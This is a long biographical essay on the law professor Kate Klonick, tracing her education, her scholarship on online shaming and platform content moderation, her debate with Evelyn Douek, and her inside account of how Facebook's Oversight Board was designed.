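# Kate Klonick: the career of a scholar of online speech

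## Who is Kate Klonick, and how was she trained?

Kate Klonick is an American law professor and journalist who studies how private companies make and enforce rules for what people may say online, without giving those people a vote. On her website, she calls this field the private governance of online speech. She is a tenured associate professor at St. John's University School of Law in Queens, New York, and a senior editor at Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

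Two pieces of research established Klonick's reputation. *The New Governors*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2018, described how the large platforms (services such as Facebook and YouTube that publish what their users post) decide what to take down. In 2019, Facebook let her watch it build the Oversight Board, the body that hears appeals against the company's content decisions and advises on its rules. According to *Kate Klonick*, a fellowship biography from the Institute for Humane Studies, she was the only scholar invited, which makes hers the only account of the Board's design by an academic who observed it from inside the company.

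Most of the dates below come from Klonick's August 2025 CV. An earlier CV, Klonick (2024), lists the Cornell Tech post under employment, but the newer one lists only a course she taught there. The Lawfare post is more recent than both CVs, and St. John's Law announced it in a faculty newsletter in spring 2026.

- 2006: A.B., Brown University
- 2012: J.D., Georgetown University Law Center
- 2012–2013: clerk to Judge Eric Vitaliano, US District Court, Brooklyn
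- 2013–2014: clerk to Judge Richard Wesley, US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit
- 2018: Ph.D. in Law, Yale Law School
- 2018–2022: assistant professor, St. John's
- Spring 2021: visiting assistant professor, Cornell Tech
- 2022 to the present: associate professor with tenure, St. John's
- 2023–2024: Fulbright Schuman Innovation Scholar at Sciences Po, Paris, and visiting professor there in spring 2024
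- By spring 2026: senior editor, Lawfare

Klonick joined St. John's as an assistant professor in 2018 and became an associate professor when she received tenure four years later. At least one online biography wrongly lists her as an associate professor from 2018.

### Why companies get to make the rules

Content moderation is how a platform decides which user posts stay up, come down or reach fewer people. The company writes rules, and software and paid reviewers check posts against them, often after another user has complained. Penalties range from a warning label to the loss of an account. The industry calls the departments that do this "trust and safety", and they do more than remove posts. Masnick (2026), in *trust & safety*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, insists that nearly all of the work has nothing to do with removing content. This is an advocate's estimate, as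 Masnick has long defended the right of platforms to moderate as they like.

Under American law, a company does not violate a user's right to free speech by deleting a post, though the user may feel that it has. The First Amendment to the US Constitution begins "Congress shall make no law", and although the Supreme Court later applied the amendment's guarantee of free speech to state and local governments, it still restrains only governments. Facebook can therefore delete a post that a city council could not lawfully punish. The company also has its own speech rights. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) a majority reasoned in much the same way about a platform that selects and arranges posts for its main feed.

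Masnick restated the principle in July 2026, after a federal court ruled against a State Department policy of refusing visas to people who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. Masnick argued that only officials, or people acting at their behest, can censor protected speech, while a private company that removes a post is choosing what to associate with. The hard cases are those in which a company may have acted at an official's behest. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued over federal officials' requests that platforms take down posts about the pandemic and elections. The Supreme Court found that they lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms or only tried to persuade them.

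The other half of the legal background is Section 230, a statute that Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The statute also protects a platform that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable, even if the Constitution would prevent a government from removing it.

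Congress wrote Section 230 to fix a problem created by two court rulings. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for libel because it did not review what it carried. Four years later a New York state court held that Prodigy, a competitor, could be liable as a publisher because it did screen its message boards. Together the rulings made it safer for online services to moderate nothing. Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating, but it does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress also excluded some sex-trafficking claims.

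The Constitution does not restrain the platforms' rules, and the statute protects the platforms from most lawsuits. Companies therefore write their own rules for a very large area of public speech. Klonick studies this area, which she came to indirectly, from psychology and property law.

### Brown, Georgetown and the courts

At Brown, Klonick took honours in modern American history. She also did enough work in cognitive neuroscience, some of it at graduate level, for her CV to list a "demonstrated second major". The science mattered more to her legal writing than the history did. According to *Kate Klonick*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cognitive and social psychology are the framework for all her research, on topics as different as shaming and intellectual property. In March 2017 she presented *The New Governors* to Brown's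 cognitive science and psychology department.

Klonick earned her J.D. from Georgetown in 2012. As a student, she was a senior editor of the Georgetown Law Journal and, according to *Kate Klonick* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, the founding editor of the journal's online edition. In 2011, the journal published her first scholarly work, a student article (called a "note") titled *Not in My Atlantic Yards: Examining Netroots' Role in Eminent Domain Reform*.

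Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays for it. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that economic development counted as a public use, which let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment scheme. Polls found overwhelming opposition, and forty-five states changed their laws. New York was one of the few that did not, and Atlantic Yards, a plan for an arena and apartment towers in Brooklyn, became the best-known local fight. According to Urban Omnibus' *Atlantic Yards Watch* (2011), one group of residents, Develop Don't Destroy Brooklyn, formed in 2004 and went to court over eminent domain. A rival coalition wanted to "mend" the project instead of ending it, and three of its member groups later set up a website to track the project's daily effects on the neighbourhood.

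"Netroots" was the word in those years for online political organising. Farrell, in *Do The Netroots Matter?*, used it for a loose coalition of bloggers, online organisers and activists from the progressive campaign group MoveOn, who saw themselves as the true Democrats within the Democratic Party. Klonick's note examined what part that kind of organising had played in the wave of state legislation. This is difficult to establish, because anger at *Kelo* ran through both parties, and with the polls so lopsided many legislatures might have acted without the bloggers. Still, the topic is a telling choice for a law student in 2011, because it let her write about people who met on the internet and tried to change a rule of property law.

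Klonick spent two years after Georgetown as a law clerk, a job in which a recent graduate researches cases and helps a judge draft opinions. She spent the first year with Judge Vitaliano at a trial court in Brooklyn and the second with Judge Wesley on the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

### Apples and Applejacks

Klonick's second early paper appeared in the Journal of the Copyright Society of the U.S.A. in spring 2013, during the first clerkship. *Comparing Apples to Applejacks* applied the cognitive science of similarity to copyright. The law needed this because a copyright owner can sue over a work that is not a literal copy, provided it is "substantially similar" to the original. In *Reframing Similarity Analysis in Copyright*, Hickey calls the tests for substantial similarity arcane and notes that they differ among federal circuits.

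Rebecca Tushnet, a copyright scholar who had advised Klonick on the project, set out its argument in 2014 in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors review work they admire. Copyright law requires people to compare works when a court decides whether a new work adds enough to be original, whether one work infringes another, or whether a borrowing is "transformative" enough to count as fair use. Klonick argued that the wording of the question changes the answer. People give more weight to shared features when they have to say how similar two things are, and to the features that differ when they have to say how different they are.

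The order of the comparison also matters. American subjects judged Mexico to be more like the United States than the United States is like Mexico. People see a stronger likeness when the more prominent item comes second, as the standard of comparison. The usual explanation, which goes back to the psychologist Amos Tversky, is that the first item's distinctive features reduce perceived similarity more than the second's do, so two things seem less alike when the familiar one, with its many known features, comes first.

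Klonick concluded that this psychology favors owners of successful works in lawsuits. When a jury asks whether the accused work is like the plaintiff's, the plaintiff's work is the baseline. If that work is famous, the accused work looks more similar to it. If an obscure author sues over a hit, the obscure work is the baseline and the hit looks less similar. The effect depends on which work serves as the baseline, and Hickey points out that courts have no consensus on this. If a court started from the accused work, the effect would be reversed.

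Pictures can also be alike in their parts or in how those parts relate. A bear with a cub is a good deal like a bird with a chick, even though a bear is not much like a bird. With some sets of pictures, most viewers pick the option that shares a component with the original as more similar. With others they pick the option that repeats the arrangement, and they are then likely to call that option the more *different* of the two as well. Klonick used this to explain why courts in fair-use cases turned toward asking what a new work is for. Copying a picture into a large searchable database leaves its parts unchanged but changes its relation to everything around it, and a court that asks about purpose is more likely to notice that change.

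Tushnet's review in Jotwell was warm but included some criticism. Klonick had proposed that an older test, under which the factfinder judges the overall look and feel of two works, might moderate these effects, but Tushnet did not see how it would. She also found it hard to identify the implications for actual cases, beyond some useful guidance for lawyers on how to frame a comparison. Klonick drew on existing research about similarity outside the law, and findings about countries or drawings may not apply to a juror who has spent a week listening to experts.

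The other article in the same review, *Judging Similarity* by Shyamkrishna Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, came somewhat closer to courtroom conditions. Its subjects saw pairs of images based on real disputes, and those who were told about the act of copying, or about the labour behind the original, rated the same images as more alike. But the subjects scored similarity on a scale and did not have to decide whether anyone had infringed.

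### A doctorate in law

A J.D. is the professional degree that American lawyers earn after college. It normally lasts three years, qualifies the holder to take the bar exam in any state, and requires no dissertation. Aspiring law professors who wanted research training used to get it in another department, such as economics or history. ABA Journal's *Yale Launches New Law PhD Program Aimed at Those with JD Degrees* reported Yale's view that other disciplines teach their own questions and standards, and that law needed a doctorate built around its own. Yale's law dean, Robert Post, said in Yale Alumni Magazine's *That's Doctor Lawyer, thank you* that the programme would "bring legal scholarship back to law".

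Yale billed the Ph.D. in Law as the first of its kind, and the first students arrived in autumn 2013. The degree is open only to people with an American J.D., according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Law school* (2012); Yale's older graduate law degrees, the LL.M. and the J.S.D., mainly serve lawyers who trained abroad. Students pay no tuition and receive a stipend. They spend two years on courses and exams and a third on a dissertation. According to TopUniversities, the dissertation can be a book-length manuscript or three law review articles, and a committee of three professors supervises it.

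Three years was a tight schedule for the degree. One candidate told the Yale Daily News that the option of a fourth year would help, and the professors Tom Tyler and Bruce Ackerman said they were open to the idea but wanted to see how things went. Klonick seems to have needed the extra time, since she was at Yale by September 2014, after finishing her second clerkship that year, and received the degree in 2018.

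Her committee still seemed broader than pure law. Jack Balkin is a constitutional scholar who writes on free speech in the digital age. He has argued that freedom of speech exists to protect a "democratic culture", in which ordinary people have a fair chance to help make the culture they live in, and that this now depends on the private companies whose networks carry their speech. Klonick used the phrase in the title of her December 2017 essay for Cato Unbound, *Democratic Culture is More than Mere Voting*.

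Joshua Knobe works in philosophy and psychology and runs experiments to test philosophers' claims about ordinary concepts. In his best-known study, from 2003, a company chairman approves a plan to increase profit, knowing but not caring that it will also harm the environment. Most people said that he harmed the environment intentionally, but when the plan helped the environment instead, few said that he helped it intentionally. Moral judgment had affected their answers to what looked like a question of fact, much as it did for the people who rated copied images as more alike.

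Tyler is a psychologist who studies why people obey rules. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he used interviews with Chicago residents to argue that people obey less because they fear punishment than because they think the authority is legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy largely by whether its procedures treat them fairly. Tyler developed the idea with police and courts in mind, but it also applies to a company that removes millions of posts and wants its users to accept those decisions. In spring 2018, her last term as a student, Klonick taught on the Law & Psychology course that Tyler ran with Gideon Yaffe.

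Balkin also founded the Information Society Project (ISP), Yale Law School's centre for the study of law, technology and free expression. It hosts fellows, runs talks and conferences, and gives scholars a place to try out unfinished work. Klonick was a resident fellow, based at the centre, while she was a doctoral student. Since 2018 she has been an affiliate fellow, a looser tie for someone whose job is elsewhere. She spent a research leave at the ISP in autumn 2019, according to ITIF, and organised a week of lunchtime sessions on Section 230 for it in June 2020.

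Klonick's research was shifting toward online speech while she was still a student. New America, a think tank where she had held a fellowship, published a short biography at the time, *Kate Klonick*, that still described her work as applying cognitive psychology to law, with interests that included torts, criminal law and evidence. But by then she had written about online shaming and was working on a paper about how social media platforms moderate content.

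## How did she come to study the rules of online speech?

Klonick began studying online platforms through her work on shaming. In the summer of 2015, many people online condemned Walter Palmer, a Minnesota dentist who had killed a well-known lion in Zimbabwe. A few weeks later, Klonick was driving through western Montana when she passed a run-down house with the word "MOLESTER" spray-painted on every side in four-foot letters. Only people on that road could see the paint, whereas Palmer had drawn critics from all over. *The Problem of Online Shaming* (Klonick, 2015), a post on Jack Balkin's blog, opened with these two scenes.

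In *Re-Shaming the Debate*, the full article behind the post, Klonick (2016) revisited a 1990s dispute among American legal scholars. Some of them wanted courts to shame offenders, for instance by making a drunk driver display a sticker on the car, because shaming is cheaper than prison. They lost the debate, but Klonick thought the worries about their proposal were still sound, and she asked whether the state should now limit the shaming that private people inflict on one another.

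She treated shaming as a way of enforcing social norms, and argued that the internet had changed the conditions for it. Online shaming is over-determined, meaning roughly that more people join in, for more reasons, than the offence warrants, and it is unclear exactly what the punishment stands for. Nobody controls how much punishment is given, and Klonick called the punishments "extreme and endless". It is also often unclear whether the crowd has the right person or the right facts. This last point is hard to test, because deserved rebukes that are soon forgotten don't make the news, so the famous cases are probably a skewed sample.

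Klonick also wanted to distinguish shaming from bullying and harassment, which people tend to confuse with it. *A New Taxonomy for Online Harms* (Klonick, 2015) took up law professor Danielle Citron's definition of "cyber harassment", which covers threats, invasions of privacy and damaging lies. The law can address some of that conduct, but it can do little when a thousand strangers each post one contemptuous remark.

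Klonick ends *Re-Shaming the Debate* by doubting that state regulation alone would work and looking to private remedies as well. In a 2017 review of her next article for Jotwell, Rebecca Tushnet explained that government in the United States cannot penalise most harassment or hate speech, although platforms can delete it.

Klonick does not seem to have explained the move at length in any interview. She comes closest in the first footnote of her next article, where she thanks Rory Van Loo, a law professor "whose own paper workshop inadvertently inspired me to pursue this topic". Van Loo studied companies that settle their customers' disputes much as a court would, and Klonick later wrote that the platforms' procedures closely resembled what he had described.

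Her journalism turned the same way a little later. In 2014 she had written for Slate about a police surveillance tool. Her three pieces there in 2016 were all about the platforms' own rules. The first, in August, was headlined "Twitter Needs to Move On From Its 'Free Speech' Ideals". The second, in September, covered Facebook's removal of a famous war photograph, and the third, in November, covered Twitter's new anti-harassment features. She had been interviewing people at the companies since January.

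### What the platforms' own people told her

In July 2016 a woman in Minnesota streamed live on Facebook the aftermath of a police officer's shooting of Philando Castile. The video disappeared mid-stream and returned hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details. Klonick (2018) opened *The New Governors* with this episode because outsiders could not check the explanation. Few people then knew how a platform decided what to remove or label, or that humans took part.

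Klonick spoke to the people who had built the moderation systems. Nicole Wong, a First Amendment lawyer, had written YouTube's early policies after Google bought the site in 2006. Jud Hoffman and Dave Willner had turned Facebook's loose guidelines into a rulebook, and Charlotte Willner had moderated posts there before the rulebook existed. Klonick also spoke to two serving Facebook executives, the manager who set up the company's outsourced teams, an anonymous supervisor, and front-line reviewers in India and Eastern Europe. She found the rules themselves in two manuals, versions 6.1 and 6.2 of the "Abuse Standards", which had leaked from an outsourcing company called oDesk.

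These sources have limits. Klonick says in a footnote that the manuals were oDesk's approximation of Facebook's rules. Her main witnesses were describing their own work years later and had some reason to remember it as principled. She cites no interview with anyone from Twitter, so her account of that company relies on press reports and public statements.

She first wanted to know why the companies moderated at all. Section 230 protected them whether they removed a post or left it up, and the lawyers who ran policy had grown up with American ideas of free speech. In 2006, two videos of Saddam Hussein's execution reached YouTube, and both broke the site's rules on violence. Wong kept the video of the hanging for its historical value and removed the one of the corpse. Turkey demanded that Google take down videos insulting Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Google blocked some of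 them inside Turkey but refused to remove them worldwide, and Turkey blocked YouTube.

Klonick found that platforms moderate speech partly out of a sense of corporate responsibility, but more for money. They sell advertising, which depends on users staying. Users lose trust and have less to respond to when a site takes down too much, but many find it unpleasant and leave when it takes down nothing. Her example is Twitter, which did very little moderation at first and which one of its executives called "the free speech wing of the free speech party". Public opinion turned against the company after GamerGate, the 2014 harassment campaigns against women in the video game industry. Twitter tightened its rules the following year, while many observers blamed its slow growth on abuse.

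In the 1990s the law professor David Post predicted a "market for rules", in which users would move to whichever network had rules they liked. Klonick thought Twitter largely fit this prediction, except that many unhappy users stayed and pressed the company to change.

### From "feel bad" to orange hats

Lawyers distinguish standards from rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of sixty-five miles an hour is a rule. A standard can fit each case closely, but two people may apply it differently. A rule is easy to apply and gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is silly.

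Facebook first moderated posts by general standards. Charlotte Willner recalled that before late 2008, the training amounted to telling reviewers to take down a post if it made them feel bad in their gut. When Dave Willner joined the policy team in 2009, the guidance was a list, about a page long, of things to delete, including Hitler and naked people, without reasons. This worked while the reviewers were recent graduates in California and most users were American students much like them. Then the volume of posts grew, people around the world joined, and the company hired reviewers in Dublin and Hyderabad. Willner said that even forty college students would not agree on what was racist.

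Willner wrote about 15,000 words of new rules, designed so that any two reviewers would reach the same result. He replaced judgments with things a person can see. He explained that you can tell people to delete photos with orange hats in them, but not photos with ugly clothes. YouTube's rules also expanded, from a single page of bullet points in 2006 to a booklet that managers kept annotating with exceptions.

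A mistake Facebook made while training a team in India shows why it needed specific rules. It gave reviewers a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, but left a general instruction at the bottom to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, Hoffman said, the team was deleting pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

Rules could also fail in cases such as bullying, which depends on who has power over whom and on their history, neither of which a reviewer can see. Facebook settled on removing a post if the person it concerned complained and was not a public figure. Hoffman was sure that some users exploited this rule, but did not know whether it had been the right decision.

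In a January 2018 essay for Techdirt, *Why the History of Content Moderation Matters*, Klonick wrote that platforms had no "Constitutional Convention" to set their values. Companies reacted to complaints one at a time and kept a rule until somebody showed that it was wrong. She thought people get angry with platforms because they imagine that each company once sat down and chose its values.

### One post through the system

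The leaked manual uses an invented threat as a training example: "I'm going to stab Lisa H. at the frat party." From Klonick's account, we can trace how Facebook would have handled such a post at the time.

1. **Upload.** Before anything appears, software compares pictures and video with databases of known illegal material. It turns each known image into a numerical signature, or "hash", that survives small alterations. A line of text about Lisa H. matches nothing, so Facebook publishes it.
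2. **Flag.** Nothing more happens until another user reports the post. The user picks a reason from a menu, and the choice affects the speed of the response. "Violence or Harmful Behavior" can send it straight to a supervisor. Suppose that the user picks "I Don't Like This Post" instead, and it joins the ordinary queue.
3. **First review.** A front-line reviewer, called Tier 3, opens it, perhaps in India or the Philippines. The reviewer can remove the post, leave it up or pass it on. The manual requires reviewers to pass on every credible threat, and it supplies a test: a threat is credible if it gives three out of time, place, method and target. This one has a method (stabbing), a target (Lisa H.) and a place (the party).
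4. **Escalation.** The post goes to a Tier 2 supervisor, who handles urgent matters and also checks samples of the front-line work. A supervisor with doubts can send it up to Tier 1, the lawyers and policy staff at headquarters. Facebook takes the post down and, if the danger seems real, tells the police.
5. **Penalty.** The author finds himself logged out. When he signs in again, a notice tells him that the post broke the Community Standards, the public version of the rules. Repeat offenders face a suspension of perhaps a day, and later a ban.

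The manual compares this with a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve. Reviewers are to treat that threat as not credible because nobody could carry it out, even though it names a date and a target.

The Lisa H. post's author could not appeal because Facebook at the time heard appeals only about suspended accounts and pages. YouTube and Twitter allowed appeals for individual posts. Facebook announced that it would allow appeals for some kinds of posts in April 2018, two weeks after Klonick's article came out.

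She was struck by how much of this resembled legal work. Reviewers decided which facts were relevant, applied multi-part tests and reasoned from examples. The manual had a list of "protected categories" much like the one in American civil rights law. She wrote that moderators act "in a capacity very similar to that of judges", a phrase that later troubled her.

### Why "governors"?

American courts had tried to fit the internet into free speech law by comparing platforms to things they already knew. Klonick examined those comparisons in light of her findings.

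Klonick first rejected the comparison between platforms and the state. The comparison rests on *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), in which the Supreme Court held that a town wholly owned by a company had to respect the First Amendment because the company was doing everything a town government does. Klonick argued that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter each control speech only on their own sites, so none has the exclusive power that the doctrine requires. She also objected that a platform bound by the First Amendment would have to carry nearly all lawful abuse, which would create an internet nobody wants.

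She was less firm about whether platforms resemble broadcasters. The Court had let the government require radio stations to cover public issues fairly because frequencies were scarce, but in 1997 it declined to extend that reasoning to the internet. Klonick thought the comparison had become more apt since then, because a few companies dominated and spam and fake news were widespread, but she did not think it described what platforms do. Platforms are also not common carriers like telephone companies, which must serve everyone, because a company that moderates is by definition not neutral about content.

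The Constitution protects newspaper editors' choices about what to print. Platforms also make choices about content, but Klonick pointed out that they do not commission what users post and, at that time, played little part in judging whether it was true. "This works like a Toyota factory, not a newsroom," Willner had told her for the September 2016 Slate piece. Of the three comparisons she rejected, this is the one where her view has done worst in court, since the majority in *Moody v. NetChoice* took the newspaper comparison seriously.

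Klonick proposed calling what platforms do governance. She took the word from scholars of administrative law, who use it for rule-making shared by public and private bodies, and she did not mean that Facebook was a government. A platform has a central body that makes rules and a procedure for applying them. It revises the rules under pressure from governments, the press, campaign groups and its own users. Free speech law had pictured two parties, the state and the speaker, and the platform was now a third party between them. It could protect a speaker from a censor, as Google had when it refused Turkey, or it could itself silence the speaker.

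These governors lack accountability. Users can leave or complain, but the company considers their views mainly for their likely effect on advertising revenue. Some users also count for more than others. In September 2016 Facebook removed the photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack after a Norwegian author posted it, then removed it again when a newspaper editor and Norway's prime minister posted it. The editor protested on his front page, and Facebook restored the photograph within hours. Drawing on a conversation with Willner, Klonick wrote that Facebook had probably removed the picture thousands of times before. As far as she knew, it had never restored it for anyone less prominent.

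As a remedy, she wanted the companies to fix their own procedures first, with notice to users, hearings and open rule-making. She thought any regulation should wait until that had failed, and should start from knowledge of how the systems work.

Klonick posted a draft of the article in March 2017. That November, while still a doctoral student, she appeared at a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology about algorithms and content moderation, according to her CV. The Harvard Law Review published the final article on 10 April 2018, the day Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first testified before the Senate.

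### Who counts as a public figure?

The napalm photograph raised a problem that *The New Governors* had only touched on. Facebook let people say harsher things about the famous than about private individuals, and after the dispute it said it would allow more newsworthy posts even if they broke its rules. Both ideas have a long history in American courts. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for libel has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The Court later extended this requirement to other public figures.

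In *Facebook v. Sullivan* (2019), Klonick and fellow legal scholar Kadri compared how courts and Facebook use the concepts of public figures and newsworthiness. (The Southern California Law Review published the final version in 2020.) Courts ask, among other things, whether a person chose to enter a public debate. That question works badly online, where a stranger's video can make someone famous overnight against their will. Facebook had tried to identify public figures partly by algorithm, but software that counts mentions may classify a person under widespread attack as a celebrity. Decisions about newsworthiness were worse still, because executives made them case by case and did not have to explain them. Klonick and Kadri hoped that the Oversight Board, which Facebook was then setting up, would bring some explanation.

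This brought Klonick back to the victims of online shaming, because a rule that gives public figures less protection is hardest on people who became public figures by being shamed.

### Douek's objection

The sharpest challenge to this line of work came from Evelyn Douek, another scholar of platform regulation, who had written about Facebook with Klonick for Slate in 2019. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argued that regulation needed a "second wave" that looked beyond correcting individual errors.

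Douek wrote that scholars and regulators imagine content moderation as a rough copy of a court, in which a hierarchy of moderators applies rules to one post after another. They therefore try to make platforms accountable by giving each user notice, reasons and an appeal. She argued that the choices that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its product, sets its software's tolerance for error or decides where to spend money, and that an appeal about a single post can't address them. She wanted companies to file annual plans for moderation and submit to audits, with a government agency to enforce these duties and develop more specific standards over time. She named *The New Governors* as a source of the view she was attacking, and quoted the line about judges.

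Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that nobody had held this "standard picture". Douek had built it from eight works in a footnote, out of hundreds, without explaining the choice. Klonick reread them and found that several described what Douek said they missed. In one, Kyle Langvardt had written that individual challenges would not translate into "anything systemic", which is Douek's own thesis. On courtroom analogies, Klonick counted five places in *The New Governors* where she had told readers to give up First Amendment comparisons. She added that if lawmakers were obsessed with single posts, the press was a more likely cause than a few academics.

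Klonick is plainly right about the analogies, but Douek has more of a case about emphasis than Klonick allows in her reply. Quoting herself in 2023, Klonick wrote that she had described "the vast majority" of content moderation as automatic, but the sentence in her 2018 article concerns only screening before publication. Two pages later in that article, she wrote that almost everything already published is reviewed only after a user flags it, and that a person does the reviewing. She gave that human process about nine pages and the automatic one about two, and her chief complaints were about unequal treatment and missing appeals, so a reader could fairly come away thinking of moderation as something like a court.

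The two scholars nevertheless agree about most of what happens inside a platform. Klonick accepted that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little, and that companies can appear fair without changing anything. She would still keep appeals as one part of a larger system, and feared that Douek's either-or framing would endanger protections that advocates had fought for. She also doubted that audits would stop companies from faking fairness, citing research in a factory where closer observation led workers to hide more of what they did.

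Klonick and Douek disagree mainly about the agency. Klonick thought that a government body with power over the least visible parts of moderation could endanger democracy, because it would give officials control over speech that the First Amendment denies them. Douek answers that speech deserves less special treatment than lawyers give it, since much moderation is also commercial. But Klonick had herself suggested in 2018 that some ordinary agency functions, such as regulating commercial speech, might help make platforms accountable.

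## What has she done at St. John's, and how did she get inside the Oversight Board?

Klonick has been at St. John's since 2018 and has had tenure since 2022. She has taught Property, Internet Law and Information Privacy, and her earlier CV also lists a colloquium on online speech. In her first autumn, she organised a conference at the school on content moderation.

An optional assignment that Klonick gave her privacy students for spring break in 2019 reached the national press. She asked them to sit somewhere public, listen to the people nearby and try to identify one of them. They could use only Google and whatever the person said loudly or displayed on clothes and bags, according to Boing Boing's *A brilliant, simple exercise to teach privacy fundamentals* (2019). Students joked that the task was a little "creepy", she recalled in NPR's *Googling Strangers* (2019). One third-year student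 found a man's full name, his occupation and his professional website, and heard him share a password.

The exercise introduced several legal ideas. American courts ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and someone who talks loudly on a train usually has none. Under the third-party doctrine, people also lose much of their constitutional protection for information they give to somebody else, such as a bank. In practice, most of us rely on obscurity, hoping that strangers won't bother to connect the details we reveal, but a phone with a search engine makes that easy.

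Klonick described the results in a New York Times essay that March. Many of the students succeeded, according to IAPP's *Student assignment tests perception of personal privacy*, though a class exercise can't show how often the trick would work. In the essay, which St. John's later reprinted, Klonick (2019) urged readers to treat every place as a small town and give strangers the privacy they would give a neighbour.

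### A request to watch

By then Facebook was designing the Oversight Board. Noah Feldman, a constitutional law professor at Harvard, had been staying with his college friend Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, when it occurred to him on a bicycle ride that the company needed a supreme court. He wrote a memo, Sandberg showed it to Mark Zuckerberg, and Zuckerberg announced the project in November 2018. Klonick (2021) credits Feldman with the idea in her New Yorker feature, *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court*.

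Klonick's academic account, which the Yale Law Journal published in June 2020, is more complicated. *The Facebook Oversight Board* dates Feldman's memo to 30 January 2018 and reports that Facebook was already working on something similar. Brent Harris, who led the team that built the Board, started that month. A group of academics and advocacy organisations was also pressing platforms to consider independent outside review.

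Klonick had some influence on the Board's creation. At an October 2020 panel, recorded in UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *Addressing the Challenges of Content Moderation* (2020), Board member John Samples called her "instrumental" in bringing the Board about, because *The New Governors* had called for fair process from private companies. Two days after Zuckerberg's announcement, she had published a New York Times essay on how to make Facebook's "Supreme Court" work. She had therefore already asked for a body of this kind before she got inside the Board.

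Klonick's Institute for Humane Studies biography says Facebook invited her, and she used the same word on the UCLA panel. But when she asked the company why it had let her in, it said no other academic or reporter had asked to join the team. She doubted this was the whole reason, and suspected that Facebook wanted the Board to look legitimate and that it could use her work "to gain elite buy-in".

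Her conditions were that she would sign no nondisclosure agreement and could tape every interview. The first confused the front-desk staff when she arrived at headquarters in June 2019, because visitors normally sign an agreement before they get a pass. An employee solved the problem by giving her a lanyard marked "N.D.A." and saying that everyone would just know she wasn't under one. She followed the project for eighteen months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing the staff.

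### Writing the charter

Harris's team had about a dozen core members, some from the United Nations, the Justice Department and the Obama White House. They began by asking outsiders what the Board should be. Facebook held two-day workshops in six cities, along with smaller meetings, and 650 people from eighty-eight countries took part. Another 1,206 answered an online questionnaire.

At the workshops, participants acted as the Board and ruled on sample cases. One was a yearbook photo of a smiling girl with a thought bubble reading "Kill All Men", which Facebook had removed as hate speech. Sixty per cent of the New York group voted to restore it, compared with forty per cent in Nairobi. The New York group couldn't work out how to write its decision as a rule. Zuckerberg had said that the Board should reflect the norms of people around the world, and Klonick concluded that this was impossible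 because no such shared norms exist.

Facebook published the final charter, a nine-page document that the staff compared to a constitution, in September 2019. Klonick's access was most useful for showing how the text changed. In June, more than twenty employees met and leaned against requiring each panel to include someone from the region where a case arose, partly because one person can't represent a whole country. By August the requirement was back because outsiders had repeatedly asked for it. The drafters made it workable by defining the regions broadly, so that the United States and Canada count as one.

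Klonick also noticed that somebody had replaced "users" with "people" throughout the charter, which seemed to extend the Board's authority to everyone on earth. Harris would say only that the feedback came from people "very high in the company". She later learned from his team that Zuckerberg had been editing the charter to make it "more approachable".

### Choosing and paying the judges

Members chosen by Facebook would seem to be Facebook's people, and so would a committee that Facebook chose to pick them. The team compromised by having Facebook choose the first co-chairs and then select the other early members with them. After that, the Board was to fill its own seats. At a meeting in August 2019, Lauren Rivera, who studies elite hiring at Northwestern University, warned that groups that choose their own members pick people like themselves.

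The workshops had also served as auditions. Employees at each table noted who listened and who took criticism well, and compared participants' votes before and after discussion to see who had changed their minds. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who sat beside Klonick in New York, learned of this later. He told her that he had never been called and wondered what he had said.

Facebook announced the board's first twenty members in May 2020, including a former prime minister of Denmark and a Nobel Peace Prize winner. It kept two members despite complaints about them. Some employees objected to Michael McConnell, a former federal judge who had argued in the Supreme Court that the Boy Scouts could exclude gay people. President Trump called Zuckerberg to complain about Pamela Karlan, a law professor who had testified against him during his first impeachment.

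A trust pays the Board's members six-figure salaries for about fifteen hours of work a week. Harris's team had considered yearly payments, which would have let Facebook review the Board's performance but also threaten its budget, and a permanent endowment, which might have kept funding the Board even if it failed. The team chose a single irrevocable gift of $130 million, enough for about six years. The trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. However, Facebook appoints the trustees, who each earn $200,000 a year.

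### What Facebook has to obey

A user who has lost an appeal inside Facebook can appeal to the Board through its website. A committee of members picks the cases, and a panel of five decides each one on written arguments. Four of the five are drawn at random, and the fifth comes from the region concerned. The panelists' names stay secret, and a majority of the whole Board must approve their decision.

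Under the rules Klonick studied, Facebook then had seven days to carry out the decision, unless doing so would break the law. That duty covered only the post in question, and Facebook decided whether to treat identical posts the same way. The Board could also recommend changes to Facebook's rules. The company had to reply publicly within thirty days but could reject the recommendations.

One of the first cases, which Klonick describes in the New Yorker, shows the difference between the Board's binding decisions and its advice. A user in France complained that the government would not authorise hydroxychloroquine and another drug as a treatment for Covid-19. Facebook removed the post because it feared that readers would medicate themselves. The Board's panel thought this unlikely, since nobody in France could buy the combination over the counter, and voted to restore the post. Facebook had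 to follow that decision, but it did not have to follow the Board's suggestion to add a link to better medical information.

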